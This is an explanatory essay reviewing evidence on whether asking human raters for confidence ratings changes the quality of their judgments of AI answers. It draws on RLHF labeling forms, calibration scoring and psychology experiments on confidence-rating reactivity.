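# Does asking human raters for numeric confidence improve or degrade their judgments of AI output?

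## What raters are asked and how their answers are scored

Companies that build AI language models pay human raters to judge what the models write. In a typical task, a rater sees two answers side by side to the same question, such as why the moon looks bigger near the horizon. Answer A explains in three sentences that the effect is an illusion and that a camera records the same size all night. Answer B is longer and better written, and explains that the air near the horizon works like a magnifying lens. The rater is then asked "Which answer is better?" and "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?"

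The person who fills in the form is the rater. The top field records the rater's verdict, and the bottom field records the rater's confidence, the stated chance that the verdict is correct. Training and testing don't require a confidence field, and many forms leave it out. Designers have had to decide largely by feel whether the field improves the verdicts, worsens them or has no effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the main training method that uses such verdicts, Lambert calls the design of these interfaces "more of an art than a science" and notes how little research exists on the effect of small changes to them.

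### Where the verdicts go

Most verdicts of this kind end up in a reward model, a second model that learns to give any answer a numerical score. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The usual link between verdicts and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out in its standard form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

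Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give 73%, 88% and 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual verdicts as probable as possible. The basic version uses only the rater's choice of A or B, so a guess about the moon counts as much as an astronomer's verdict. The reward model can pick up the difference only indirectly, when raters split on similar comparisons. Some variants require a bigger gap where the rater reported a stronger preference.

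Scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check unaided, depends on the same sort of judgment. For example, a person might read a debate between two AI systems about a disputed claim and then rule the claim true or false. Often nobody checks these rulings for mistakes, so it would help a great deal to know which ones are unreliable.

### The forms in use

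The simplest forms collect only a verdict. Lambert's examples include thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer, a 1–5 rating of one answer, and a choice between two answers, with a button for a tie, on the public testing site Arena.

Forms differ most in what they let a rater do with a hard pair. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters could choose A, B, a tie, or "both bad / cannot judge". A rater who found the error in both answers and a rater who could follow neither would both choose that last option, though the first knows far more. *PADMÉ* (2026), a project on testing automatic evaluators of AI agents, made its raters pick a side even when the two conversations were hard to separate, then press a key for 0 (a guess), 50 (leaning one way) or 100 (certain). These numbers cannot be read as percent chances of being right, because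 a rater who guesses between two options is right half the time, so a 0 corresponds to a probability of about 50%. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), in which six people compared answers to coding requests on behalf of a described user, offered Low, Medium and High, which are vaguer but avoid this problem.

Many forms use a single scale to record both which answer is better and by how much. For *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, raters chose among five options, from "Completion A is much better" to "Completion B is much better", with "Tie" in the middle. The developers then counted "much" and "slightly" better as the same win because the finer scale did not change how the models ranked, though they thought it helped raters gain confidence in their answers. Lambert describes an eight-step scale from early work at Anthropic that had no middle step and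 so allowed no ties. The developers also reduced those ratings to A or B for training. Averaging grades can hide disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of graded comparisons, averaged the three grades per item that agreed most and rounded the result. A final grade of 0 means "A = B", but it can come from raters who disagreed about which answer was slightly better.

On other forms, raters give a probability. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, had workers on a medical crowdsourcing platform state the chance that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. That number gives both the verdict and the confidence, so 20% for "blast" means "not a blast" with 80% confidence. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that a confidence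 rating of "4" means little outside the experiment that produced it, while anyone can check a 0.7 against how often the person is right.

### How sure, and how much better

A grade such as "slightly better" expresses preference strength, which is how much better the rater thinks one output is than the other. This is different from the rater's confidence in that judgment. If two recipes are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, a rater can be certain that the clean copy is only slightly better. If two answers give different doses of the same medicine, one safe and one dangerous, a rater without medical training knows that one answer is far better but doesn't know which.

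*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) defines strength as the distance between the values of the two outputs to the person choosing, and notes that a choice alone reveals only the direction. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) shows why confidence and strength are so hard to separate once the choices have been collected. It adds a noise term q to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the probability of choosing A becomes σ((r(A) − r(B)) / q). A gap in value of 1 with noise of 0.5 gives 88%, as does a gap of 4 with noise of 2. The recipes and the medicines could therefore produce the same pattern of choices, and no amount of such data on one pair would distinguish them.

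Instructions to raters often fail to separate how much better one output is from how confident the rater is. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a testbed for training methods, told raters to choose a "slightly better" option both when the difference was very small and when it was unclear. About 18% of the collected preferences carried one of the "slightly" labels, and nobody can tell which raters meant "small" and which meant "unsure". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) asked raters how confident they were, but on a nine-point scale from one summary to the other that looks much like a scale for strength of preference.

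Stronger preferences do seem to be more reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their old answers. They favored the same response in 34 of the 46 cases they had first graded "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better" (58.6%). With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. In a far larger audit, Khorasani and colleagues used some raters' grades on HelpSteer3 items to predict whether another rater would take the same side. That rater agreed 96.35% of the time where the grades were weak and 100% where they were medium or strong. But they counted only items on which all the raters other than the one being predicted agreed with one another, which raises every figure toward 100%, and they state that the result does not establish calibrated confidence. Results about preference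 strength are at best indirect evidence about confidence.

### Three raters with the same accuracy

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each judge 100 comparisons that have a checkable answer, and each is right on 70. Ana reports 90% confidence in every verdict, and Ben reports 70%. Chloe reports 90% on 50 verdicts, of which 45 are right, and 50% on the other 50, of which 25 are right.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right. Ben and Chloe are perfectly calibrated, while Ana is overconfident by 20 points. Resolution is how well stated confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Chloe has some resolution, but Ana and Ben have none because each always states the same confidence.

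The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average of (f − c)² over all comparisons, where f is the stated probability and c is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right verdict adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81, so Ana scores (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. Ben scores (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21. Chloe's confident half adds 4.5 and her 50% half adds 12.5, so she scores (4.5 + 12.5) / 100 = 0.17. Ana's overconfidence cancels out the benefit of her accuracy, and she scores the same as a person who wrote 50% on every form without reading the answers.

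| Rater | Right out of 100 | Brier score | Log score | ECE | Calibration error (squared) | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, always 90% | 70 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ben, always 70% | 70 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe, 90% or 50% | 70 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The last two columns come from a decomposition that Fleming and Lau lay out:

Brier score = variance of the outcomes + calibration error − resolution

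At 70% accuracy, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three raters. Calibration error and resolution are both averages over groups of verdicts with the same stated confidence, weighted by group size. Calibration error averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the share right in each group. Resolution averages the squared gap between each group's share right and the overall 70%. Calibration error adds 0.04 to Ana's score, and resolution subtracts 0.04 from Chloe's.

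The log score replaces the squared gap with the negative logarithm of the probability that the rater gave to what turned out to be true. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. A wrong verdict at 99% confidence gets a penalty of 0.98 on the Brier score and 4.6 on the log score, and at 100% the log penalty is infinite. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes these two as perhaps the most popular measures built on proper scoring rules, under which nobody can expect to gain by misreporting. The Brier score meets this condition because a rater who believes the chance of being right is p and reports q has an expected penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The rater's report affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p.

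Expected calibration error, or ECE, has no such protection. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighted by bin size. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to people's confidence in their own decisions. The table shows its weakness, since Ben and Chloe both get a perfect score of zero. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a classifier can also reach an ECE of zero while ignoring its input. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) extends the problem to every calibration measure then in use, because always stating the average scores at least as well as giving honest, informative answers. A platform that paid raters by ECE would therefore reward them for answering as Ben does.

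Only Chloe's numbers help a platform decide which verdicts to recheck. If it can recheck 50 of the 100 comparisons, it can choose the 50 where she gave 50% confidence and catch 25 of her 30 mistakes. A random half of Ana's or Ben's verdicts would contain about 15. Ana's overconfidence is easy to correct, because once the platform knows that she is right only 70% of the time when she says 90%, it can replace her 90s with 70s. Her numbers would then be the same as Ben's, but no such correction would show which of their verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

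Real novices can start out about as badly as Ana. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people with no medical training stated the probability that a blood cell was a blast. At the start, they were close to 70% accurate. Their calibration error was 0.062 to 0.067 and their resolution 0.047 to 0.059, depending on the group. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful set of forecasts should have higher resolution than calibration error, and on average these novices' forecasts did not. The fitted calibration curve implies that when they said 90%, the cell was a blast about two-thirds of the time. One group then practiced with an AI that displayed cautious probabilities, and its calibration error fell to 0.041.

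Resolution also depends on how hard the task is. Fleming and Lau explain that people separate their right answers from their wrong ones better on easy tasks, so we learn little about raters by comparing resolution between an easy batch and a hard one. This is why Ana, Ben and Chloe all have the same accuracy, 70%, in the example.

All of these scores assume a correct answer, and matters of taste may not have one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, and the hired raters agreed with the researchers on 77%. A rater who claimed 90% confidence on every comparison would look overconfident when scored by that agreement, however good their work was. The researchers used agreement in place of correctness. For each rater, they looked for the point on the nine-point scale above which they expected the rater's labels to match their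 own 80% of the time, which makes sense only if raters can use the scale differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic possibility that some answers express no stable preference at all. On one dataset, it found that most raters were more consistent than chance and that consistency varied gradually, with no clear cutoff between good and bad raters. If a rater would give a different verdict on another day, "the chance that it is correct" has no clear meaning, though the rater could still state the chance of giving the same verdict again.

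### Three questions, and who has to be in the comparison

Evidence about confidence fields comes from places as different as vision laboratories and intelligence agencies, and studies that sound alike often measure different things. Three questions keep them apart:

1. Does asking for confidence change the verdict, or the work behind it? Psychologists call such a change reactivity.
2. Does the number carry information that the verdict lacks?
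3. Does using the number improve the result, for example a better reward model or fewer wrong decisions?

Suppose a platform adds a confidence field and its raters behave like Chloe. Their numbers carry information, but perhaps the same raters would have been right on 75 comparisons without the field, five more than they were with it, because grading themselves took effort. The platform couldn't tell from its own data. It would need a second group, assigned at random, to judge the same comparisons without a confidence field. The novices who judged blood cells all stated probabilities throughout, so we can learn a lot from that experiment about the quality of their numbers, but nothing about whether stating them changed their judgments.

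Even when the confidence question comes after the verdict, it can still affect the verdict, because every rater expects it after the first item. A scale that combines verdict and confidence never collects an unaffected verdict.

In *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review of research on how people monitor their own thinking, Double and Birney (2019) recommend running experiments both with and without the confidence question. They also warn that equal average performance with and without the question does not rule out reactivity, since the question can help self-confident people and hurt diffident ones by a similar amount. The same pattern would inflate the apparent value of the confidence ratings, because raising the performance of people who give high ratings and lowering that of people who give low ones makes confidence track accuracy better than it would if nobody had been asked.

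Testing whether using the confidence numbers helps requires another comparison, of the same data with and without them. The summarization researchers ran a version of this. Labels below a confidence threshold were less useful to the reward model than labels above it, so the numbers carried information, but the most obvious way to use them, discarding the low-confidence labels, made the model worse. Because every rater used the confidence scale, this comparison can't show whether being asked for confidence changed their judgments (reactivity).

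In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, some workers gave plain labels and others gave probabilities, while blasts made up 20% of the images for everyone. Asking for probabilities reduced misses of these rare cells, and correcting the crowd's probabilities for systematic bias improved both the labels and the image classifiers trained on them. Because the probabilities replaced the verdict question, the experiment compares two ways of answering and cannot isolate the effect of adding a confidence field under an ordinary verdict.

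### Hopes and fears as testable claims

People who add a confidence field tend to expect one of two benefits. The first is that raters will take more care, because having to put a number on a verdict may make them notice a doubt and reread the text. If so, raters with the field should be right more often than raters without it, and probably slower.

The other expected benefit is better weighting of raters' answers. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) describes a scheme that checks how often each rater agrees with others at each level of stated confidence and adjusts that rater's confidence accordingly. The case for using confidence is clearest where majority voting fails. In older laboratory data that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed, students missed 51.1% of blasts when only one cell in ten was a blast. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is even less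 likely to be right. Three independent voters who each have a chance p of being right produce a correct majority with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is below p whenever p is below one half. If ten people each say "40% blast", all ten vote no, but their probabilities still show that the cell is suspicious if someone knows how to correct them.

One of several concerns about asking for confidence is that it may divide raters' attention. *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised* gives the usual explanation of how a confidence prompt affects performance, which is that it makes people attend to their own thinking in a way they otherwise would not. It cites some studies in which performance fell and others in which it rose among people who were already confident. A rater who has two long answers to read may pay less attention to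 them while also assessing their own confidence.

Numeric scales can also suggest false precision. A rater using a slider from 0 to 100 can answer 73, and whoever receives the data may treat that as different from a 70. The blood-cell novices used the scale much more coarsely. Almost half of their early responses were at or below 10% or at or above 90%, and some people kept returning to a few favorite values.

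The last fear is that raters will give a number instead of examining the output. A rater who is unsure about a claim about the moon may feel less need to look it up if they can write "60". So far, the evidence for this is only by analogy. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall quality scores reflected factual errors and inconsistencies much less than refusals to answer, so a single figure can hide the failures that matter most. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared people who rated answers one at a time with people who ranked them against each other. The rankers wrote longer explanations with more detail about the differences, and the two formats sometimes favored different answers. Both findings make it plausible that the layout of a form affects how closely people read, but neither study added or removed a confidence field. A direct test would plant factual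 errors in the answers, give half of the raters a confidence field, and count how many errors each half finds.

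## Quick visual judgments with and without a confidence rating

Psychologists have run a simple version of that test with pictures instead of text. A person decides which of two colors fills more of a rectangle, or which of two boxes holds more dots. They do this a few hundred times, and the experimenter controls which trials also ask for a confidence rating. Every picture has a correct answer, so mistakes are easy to count. These experiments can therefore answer the first of the three questions, whether asking changes the verdict or the work behind it. Several also bear on the second, since they record whether high ratings go with right choices. They don't address the third, because nobody used the ratings to improve anything.

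According to many theories of decision making, people compute confidence automatically as they choose. If so, there is reason to expect that asking for a confidence rating has no effect on their judgments, because they only report what they have already computed.

### A rating after each choice

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making*, ran two experiments with 28 people each at Beijing Normal University. In the first, people judged whether orange or blue covered more of a rectangle. In the second, they judged which of two circles held more dots, where one circle had 50 and the other had 51 to 75. Everyone saw 400 pictures in four lists of 100. On two lists, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each choice. On the other two, they instead pressed whichever of the four rating keys the computer highlighted, which kept the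 second key press but removed the need to think about confidence. Each correct choice earned a small bonus on all four lists.

In the first experiment, people were right on 82% of the pictures when they rated their confidence and on 79% when they pressed the highlighted key instead. Their median time to choose, excluding the time spent on the rating, was 1.74 seconds with the rating and 1.52 seconds without it. In the second experiment, accuracy was 1.4 points higher with the rating (87% against 85% after rounding), and the median times were 1.06 seconds with it and 0.94 seconds without it.

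The evidence that asking for confidence ratings slows people down is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them more accurate. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. For response time, it was about 510 in the first experiment and 159 in the second, which is overwhelming evidence. For accuracy, it was just under 4 in both, which is only modest evidence. People's confidence ratings also distinguished their right choices from their wrong ones in both experiments.

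### More cautious or more distracted

Li and colleagues considered two reasons why a confidence question might slow people down. Rating confidence could be a second task that competes with the judgment for attention, or repeated questions about confidence could remind people that they might be wrong, so they look longer before choosing. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers used the drift-diffusion model, a standard mathematical account of fast choices between two options.

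The model represents a choice as a running tally of evidence. Suppose a rectangle is mostly orange. The tally starts halfway between two boundaries, one for "orange" and one for "blue". As the person looks, the evidence favors orange on average but is noisy, so the tally moves up and down. The person chooses the color whose boundary the tally reaches first, which is a mistake if noise has carried it to "blue".

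Three quantities matter here. The drift rate, v, is how fast the tally moves toward the correct boundary on average, and it reflects how good the incoming evidence is. The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the two boundaries, and it reflects how much evidence a person demands before choosing. Non-decision time, t₀, covers everything else, such as taking in the picture and moving a finger. In the simplest version, with the amount of noise fixed at 1, the model gives

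P(right) = σ(v × a)

average response time = t₀ + (a / 2v) × tanh(v × a / 2)

σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and tanh is a curve that rises from 0 toward 1. The table shows an invented example. Its first row uses round numbers close to the values fitted to young adults' data on the orange-and-blue task.

| | Boundary a | Drift v | Non-decision time | Right | Average time |
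|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence question | 1.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 s | 73.9% | 1.29 s |
| More cautious | 1.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 s | 76.9% | 1.47 s |
| Distracted, worse evidence | 1.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 s | 70.7% | 1.30 s |
| Distracted, slower to start or respond | 1.60 | 0.65 | 0.88 s | 73.9% | 1.47 s |

A cautious person and a person who is slow to respond take equally long, but only the cautious one makes fewer mistakes. A person who takes in worse evidence makes more mistakes. Researchers who fit the model also use the full distributions of response times for right and wrong choices to help distinguish these cases.

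In both of Li and colleagues' experiments, rating confidence raised the boundary, by 0.26 in the first (95% credible interval 0.18 to 0.35) and by 0.22 in the second (0.13 to 0.31). The estimated changes in drift rate (0.02 and 0.03) and non-decision time (0.01 and 0.03) were small, and all four intervals included zero. This is the pattern that greater caution would produce. In the invented example, a boundary shift of 0.25 adds 3 points of accuracy and 0.18 seconds, which is close to what happened in the first experiment.

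The model shows that people behaved as if they demanded more evidence, but it doesn't show why. The explanation based on feelings of uncertainty is Li and colleagues' interpretation. *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* (Desender, Boldt and colleagues, 2019) offers some support, finding that the confidence people reported in one choice predicted where they set the boundary for the next. But the same link might exist in people who never have to report their confidence. People who raise their boundary gain accuracy by taking more time, and an experimenter could probably get a similar improvement by telling them to slow down.

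### A larger replication, with depressed patients

Li and colleagues adapted their procedure from a 2020 experiment by Wei Lei and colleagues, which also found that ratings made people slower and more accurate. The newest replication, *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also comes from Lei's group. The researchers gave the orange-and-blue task to 97 healthy people aged 15 to 24 and 94 patients of similar age with major depression. Each person judged the same 100 pictures twice, once with a confidence rating and once with the highlighted key, and had four seconds to choose.

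When healthy participants rated their confidence, they were right 74.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% without ratings, and took about 45 milliseconds longer. The patients took about 72 milliseconds longer with ratings, and their accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.1%, which could be chance. Both groups raised their boundaries. The patients gave lower ratings on average (2.76 against 3.11 out of 4), but their ratings separated right choices from wrong ones about as well as the healthy group's did.

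Caution alone doesn't fully account for the healthy group's gain. Their average boundary rose from 1.623 to 1.730, which by the formula above is worth about 1.3 points of accuracy, less than half of the 2.9 they gained. For the patients, the same calculation gives about one point, which matches their gain. This check is rough because group averages fit the formula only approximately. The healthy participants may also have taken in better evidence when they had to rate themselves, but Zhang and colleagues' analyses conflict on this. They found no reliable change in drift rate in either group when they compared the model's estimates directly, but an ordinary test on one estimate per person showed the healthy group's drift rate rising from 0.647 to 0.705. The first method deserves more trust because the second ignores how uncertain each person's estimate is.

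### Verdict and confidence on the same buttons

In all of these experiments, people chose first and rated their confidence afterwards. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, argued that this order hides most of any effect of rating on choices. The choice on trial 5, for example, can be affected only by the ratings on trials 1 to 4 and by knowing that another rating is coming. Double and Birney therefore had people decide and rate in a single response.

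Their participants, psychology students in Australia, saw two squares for 0.16 seconds, one with 45 dots and one with 55. In some blocks they then clicked "left" or "right". In others they clicked "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" or "definitely right". Double and Birney ignored the difference between "definitely" and "maybe" when they scored accuracy. They set no time limit for answering.

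People were slower and less accurate when four buttons merged the choice with the confidence rating. In the first experiment, 39 students were right on 75% of trials with the merged buttons and 78% with the plain ones, and they took 1.55 seconds instead of 1.17. The second experiment added a condition in which students clicked "left" or "right" and then answered a separate question about whether they were definitely or only maybe correct. Accuracy was 71.3% with merged buttons, about eight points lower than with the separate question (79.8%) or no confidence question (79.2%). The separate question did not measurably reduce accuracy or slow students down.

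Double and Birney's third experiment tested whether the harm from merged buttons came from judging confidence while still deciding, or just from having four buttons instead of two. Eighty students did the task with merged and plain buttons, and half of them saw a blank screen for 4.5 seconds between the dots and the buttons. This pause should remove the harm if judging confidence while deciding was the cause, because people would have made up their minds before the buttons appeared, but not if the number of buttons was. The harm was large in the group that didn't wait. People who waited were still somewhat slower with four buttons, but no less accurate.

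This is good evidence that timing matters, but weaker evidence that confidence itself is the cause. Searching through any four buttons might disturb a student's fading impression of dots they have just glimpsed, whereas a student who settled on "left" four seconds earlier no longer has an impression to disturb. A stricter control would keep four buttons but remove the confidence rating, for instance by using two "left" and two "right" buttons with a frame around the ones to use. Li and colleagues' highlighted key provided this kind of control for the separate rating, but the merged format still needs an equivalent.

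Double and Birney didn't fit the drift-diffusion model to their data, but slower and less accurate choices look more like the distracted rows of the table than the cautious one. They suggest that people judge confidence partly from things unrelated to the dots, such as how good they think they are at such tasks and how well the last few trials went, and that considering these during the decision takes attention from the dots. They acknowledge that this is an inference, and that people might instead weigh parts of the same evidence differently.

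*Reporting confidence decreases response and change-of-mind accuracy in a perceptual decision task* describes three experiments in which people gave a first answer to a visual problem and then a final one. Here too, reporting confidence together with the first answer generally lowered accuracy. People who rated their confidence separately, between the two answers, changed their minds less often than people who watched a blank screen. Their changes were also less likely to fix a mistake, so their final answers improved less. Part of that loss may come from doing any task between the two answers.

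The researchers had expected rating confidence to help people revise. *Reporting Confidence Reduces the Benefits of Response Revisions* (Siedlecka, Litwin and Paulewicz, 2025), a conference summary, reports the same loss in both visual and memory tasks. In *No Evidence of Metacognitive Assessment Improving Metacognitive Regulation or Task Performance* (2026), the same team tested how assessing confidence affects people's use of hints and time in a word-recognition task, and found no convincing effect on performance.

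### Why the results differ

Older experiments had mixed results. According to Li and colleagues, Baranski and Petrusic reported in 2001 that people who rated their confidence took longer to compare the lengths of lines but were no more accurate, and they reported similar results for another visual task in 2003.

*The Effect of Confidence Rating on a Primary Visual Task* (Bonder and Gopher, 2019) is often cited as evidence that rating confidence helps. Its 44 students had to spot which side of a briefly shown square had a gap. During 200 practice trials, one group rated their confidence from 0 to 100, a second had a pause of the same length instead, and a third did the plain task. All three groups then did 400 trials without ratings. In those later trials, the group that had practiced with ratings was more accurate than the plain group and no slower on correct answers. But the plain group's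 results came from an earlier publication, and the comparison with the pause group is more telling. The difference between the rating and pause groups fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053 in the later trials, 0.089 overall), so some of the benefit could come from the pause between trials. Bonder and Gopher also describe their raters as underconfident, but that may be an artifact of the scale, on which 0 meant "a complete guess", as it did in *PADMÉ*, and not a 0% chance of being right.

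Setting the recent experiments side by side makes it easier to see which differences in design could matter.

| Experiment | When people rated confidence | Picture visible | Deadline for the choice | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, colors | After the choice | Until the choice | None described | +3 | +0.22 s |
| Li and colleagues, dots | After the choice | Until the choice | None described | +1.4 | +0.11 s |
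| Zhang and colleagues, healthy | After the choice | Until the choice | 4 s | +2.9 | +0.05 s |
| Zhang and colleagues, depressed | After the choice | Until the choice | 4 s | +1.0 | +0.07 s |
| Double and Birney, second experiment | After the choice | 0.16 s | None | +0.6 | 0.00 s |
| Double and Birney, first experiment | In the same response | 0.16 s | None | −3 | +0.38 s |
| Double and Birney, second experiment | In the same response | 0.16 s | None | −7.9 | +0.28 s |

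The timing of the confidence question explains more of the difference in results than any other factor. Every loss of accuracy in the table occurred when raters gave their choice and their confidence in a single response, and a separate rating after the choice never made the choice worse.

Studies disagree about whether a separate rating helps. Double and Birney suggest two reasons why theirs had no effect. They set no deadline, and the same people worked both with and without the question, which may have kept its influence from building up over many trials. Neither reason explains the disagreement well on its own, because Li and colleagues also switched people back and forth, apparently with no deadline for the choice, and saw an effect twice. Li and colleagues suggest that older experiments found no effect because they had so many trials that people got tired. But Double and Birney used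 216 trials per person, fewer than the 400 that Li and colleagues used.

Experiments that switch the same people between blocks with and without confidence ratings may underestimate the effect of asking for them. Bonder and Gopher's later trials offer weak evidence that people keep checking themselves after the ratings stop. If they do, the measured difference between the blocks shrinks. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires many more participants, because people differ so much in skill.

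The two teams may disagree less about accuracy than it first seems. Double and Birney's separate question produced a difference of 0.6 points, and the reported statistics imply a margin of error of roughly two points either way. A true gain of 1.4 points, like the one in Li and colleagues' second experiment, would be well within that range. The response times are harder to reconcile, because Double and Birney found no slowing and nearly everyone else did.

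The two teams' experiments differed in how long the picture stayed up, though neither team tested the effect of this. In the Chinese experiments, people could keep looking until they chose, so being more cautious gave them more evidence. Double and Birney's students saw the dots for only 0.16 seconds, so caution couldn't give them more. This would explain why asking for confidence produced neither a gain nor a delay in their study. It is harder to explain why Bonder and Gopher still found some benefit when they showed their square for only 0.08 seconds, although their participants were also told after every trial whether they had been right.

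Lei is an author of the 2020 experiment, Li and colleagues' paper and the replication with patients, and all three used the same basic procedure, with the highlighted key as the comparison. If the highlighted-key task distracts people more than a confidence rating does, some of the apparent benefit of rating comes from worse performance in the control condition. An experiment with a third condition, in which people choose and then do nothing, would settle this. For now, it seems that a separate rating usually makes people a little slower, sometimes improves their accuracy by a few percentage points, and rarely makes the choice worse.

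### From dots to paragraphs

The merged buttons closely resemble the scales on which raters compare AI answers. If "A" and "B" replace "left" and "right", then "definitely left, maybe left, maybe right, definitely right" becomes a four-step preference scale. The nine-point scale in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* is the closest match, because its steps were meant to express confidence. On most other graded scales, like the five options used for *Command A*, raters indicate how much better one answer is. These scales have the same layout and also require a second judgment in the same click, but judging the size of a difference may draw on the same evidence as judging its direction. If so, by Double and Birney's account, the second judgment should interfere less with the first.

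These experiments used dots and colored rectangles, so they haven't tested whether a merged scale makes raters worse at judging text, or whether a separate confidence question makes them better. Raters of text spend minutes on a comparison and the text stays on the screen, so a rater who settles on B before looking at the scale is in much the same position as the students who waited 4.5 seconds and whose judgments were not harmed. But a rater who wavers between "slightly better" and "much better" while still comparing the two answers is closer to the students whose judgments were harmed.

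Raters judging text can also be careful in more ways, such as rereading a sentence or looking up a fact. But this takes far more effort than looking at a rectangle for another fifth of a second, and a confidence question may not be enough to prompt it. The extra time could also be noticeable. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, participants took about 14% longer per choice, not counting the time for the rating itself. Raters who slowed down by the same proportion would finish roughly one-eighth fewer comparisons in an hour.

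## Reasoning puzzles and strategic games with and without a confidence question

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a nonverbal reasoning test. Each puzzle shows a grid of shapes with one piece missing, and the test taker has to work out the grid's rule and pick the piece that completes it. Solving these puzzles is more like checking an argument than comparing two boxes of dots is, because people have to form an idea, test it and decide how long to keep trying.

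Psychologists have compared people who solve reasoning puzzles with and without a confidence question, and economists have run similar comparisons with gambles and games for money. These comparisons can show whether asking for confidence changes people's answers or how they reach them. Some also show whether the confidence ratings are informative, but none of the experiments used the ratings to improve a result.

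### Self-confident and diffident puzzle solvers

In their review of reactivity, Double and Birney describe two experiments on Raven's puzzles that they published in 2017. In the first, students who rated their confidence after each puzzle did better than students who gave no ratings, and took no longer. Double and Birney later put the typical effect at about 0.4 standard deviations. That would be about one extra puzzle on the twelve-puzzle version of the test they used after the first experiment.

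In the second experiment, older adults took other reasoning tests before the puzzles and said how good they thought they were at reasoning. Giving confidence ratings during the puzzles helped the self-confident people and hurt the less confident ones, so people who gave ratings scored about the same on average as people who didn't. The pattern remained when Double and Birney accounted for scores on the earlier tests, so differences in reasoning ability didn't fully explain it.

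Double and Birney's explanation is that a confidence rating brings to mind what people already believe about themselves. Someone who thinks "I'm good at these" may keep working on a hard puzzle, while someone who thinks "I'm hopeless at these" may give up on it. This effect is very different from the hoped-for one, in which rating an answer makes people look at it again.

### The word "confident"

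To tell these explanations apart, Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, ran two experiments with online workers. Everyone saw two easy examples, predicted their score as a percentage, and then solved twelve puzzles that gradually got harder. After each puzzle, everyone gave a rating on the same six-point scale from 0% to 100%.

In the first experiment, one group rated how confident they were that they had solved the puzzle. Another group looked at two colored squares and rated how confident they were that the colors were identical. The control group saw the same squares but rated to what extent the colors were the same. If any effect comes from reflecting on one's answers, only the first group should differ from the controls, whereas both confidence groups should differ if it comes from the word "confident".

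The second experiment kept the ordinary confidence rating and the control rating, and added a group who rated how *likely* their answer was to be correct. This group reflected on their answers without seeing the word "confident".

| Experiment | Rating after each puzzle | People | Average score out of 12 | Tie between predicted and actual score, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Confident" about the answer | 34 | 7.06 | Stronger (p = 0.048) |
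| First | "Confident" about the squares | 34 | 7.18 | Stronger (p = 0.034) |
| First | "To what extent", about the squares | 34 | 6.88 | (controls) |
| Second | "Confident" about the answer | 40 | 5.98 | Stronger (p = 0.029) |
| Second | "Likely", about the answer | 42 | 6.52 | No clear change (p = 0.237) |
| Second | "To what extent", about the squares | 39 | 6.33 | (controls) |

None of the average scores differed reliably from the controls'. But among people who kept seeing the word "confident", those who had predicted a high score tended to get one, even if the word only ever referred to colored squares. Controls who predicted a high score did no better than those who predicted a low one.

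This is evidence against the idea that reflecting on one's answers causes the effect. The people who rated their confidence in the squares never had to reflect on their puzzle answers, yet they showed the same pattern as the people who did. Those who reflected on their answers when the question used the word "likely" didn't score measurably higher than people who had only looked at squares. Double and Birney conclude that researchers should use more neutral wording, and a rating platform could do the same at no cost.

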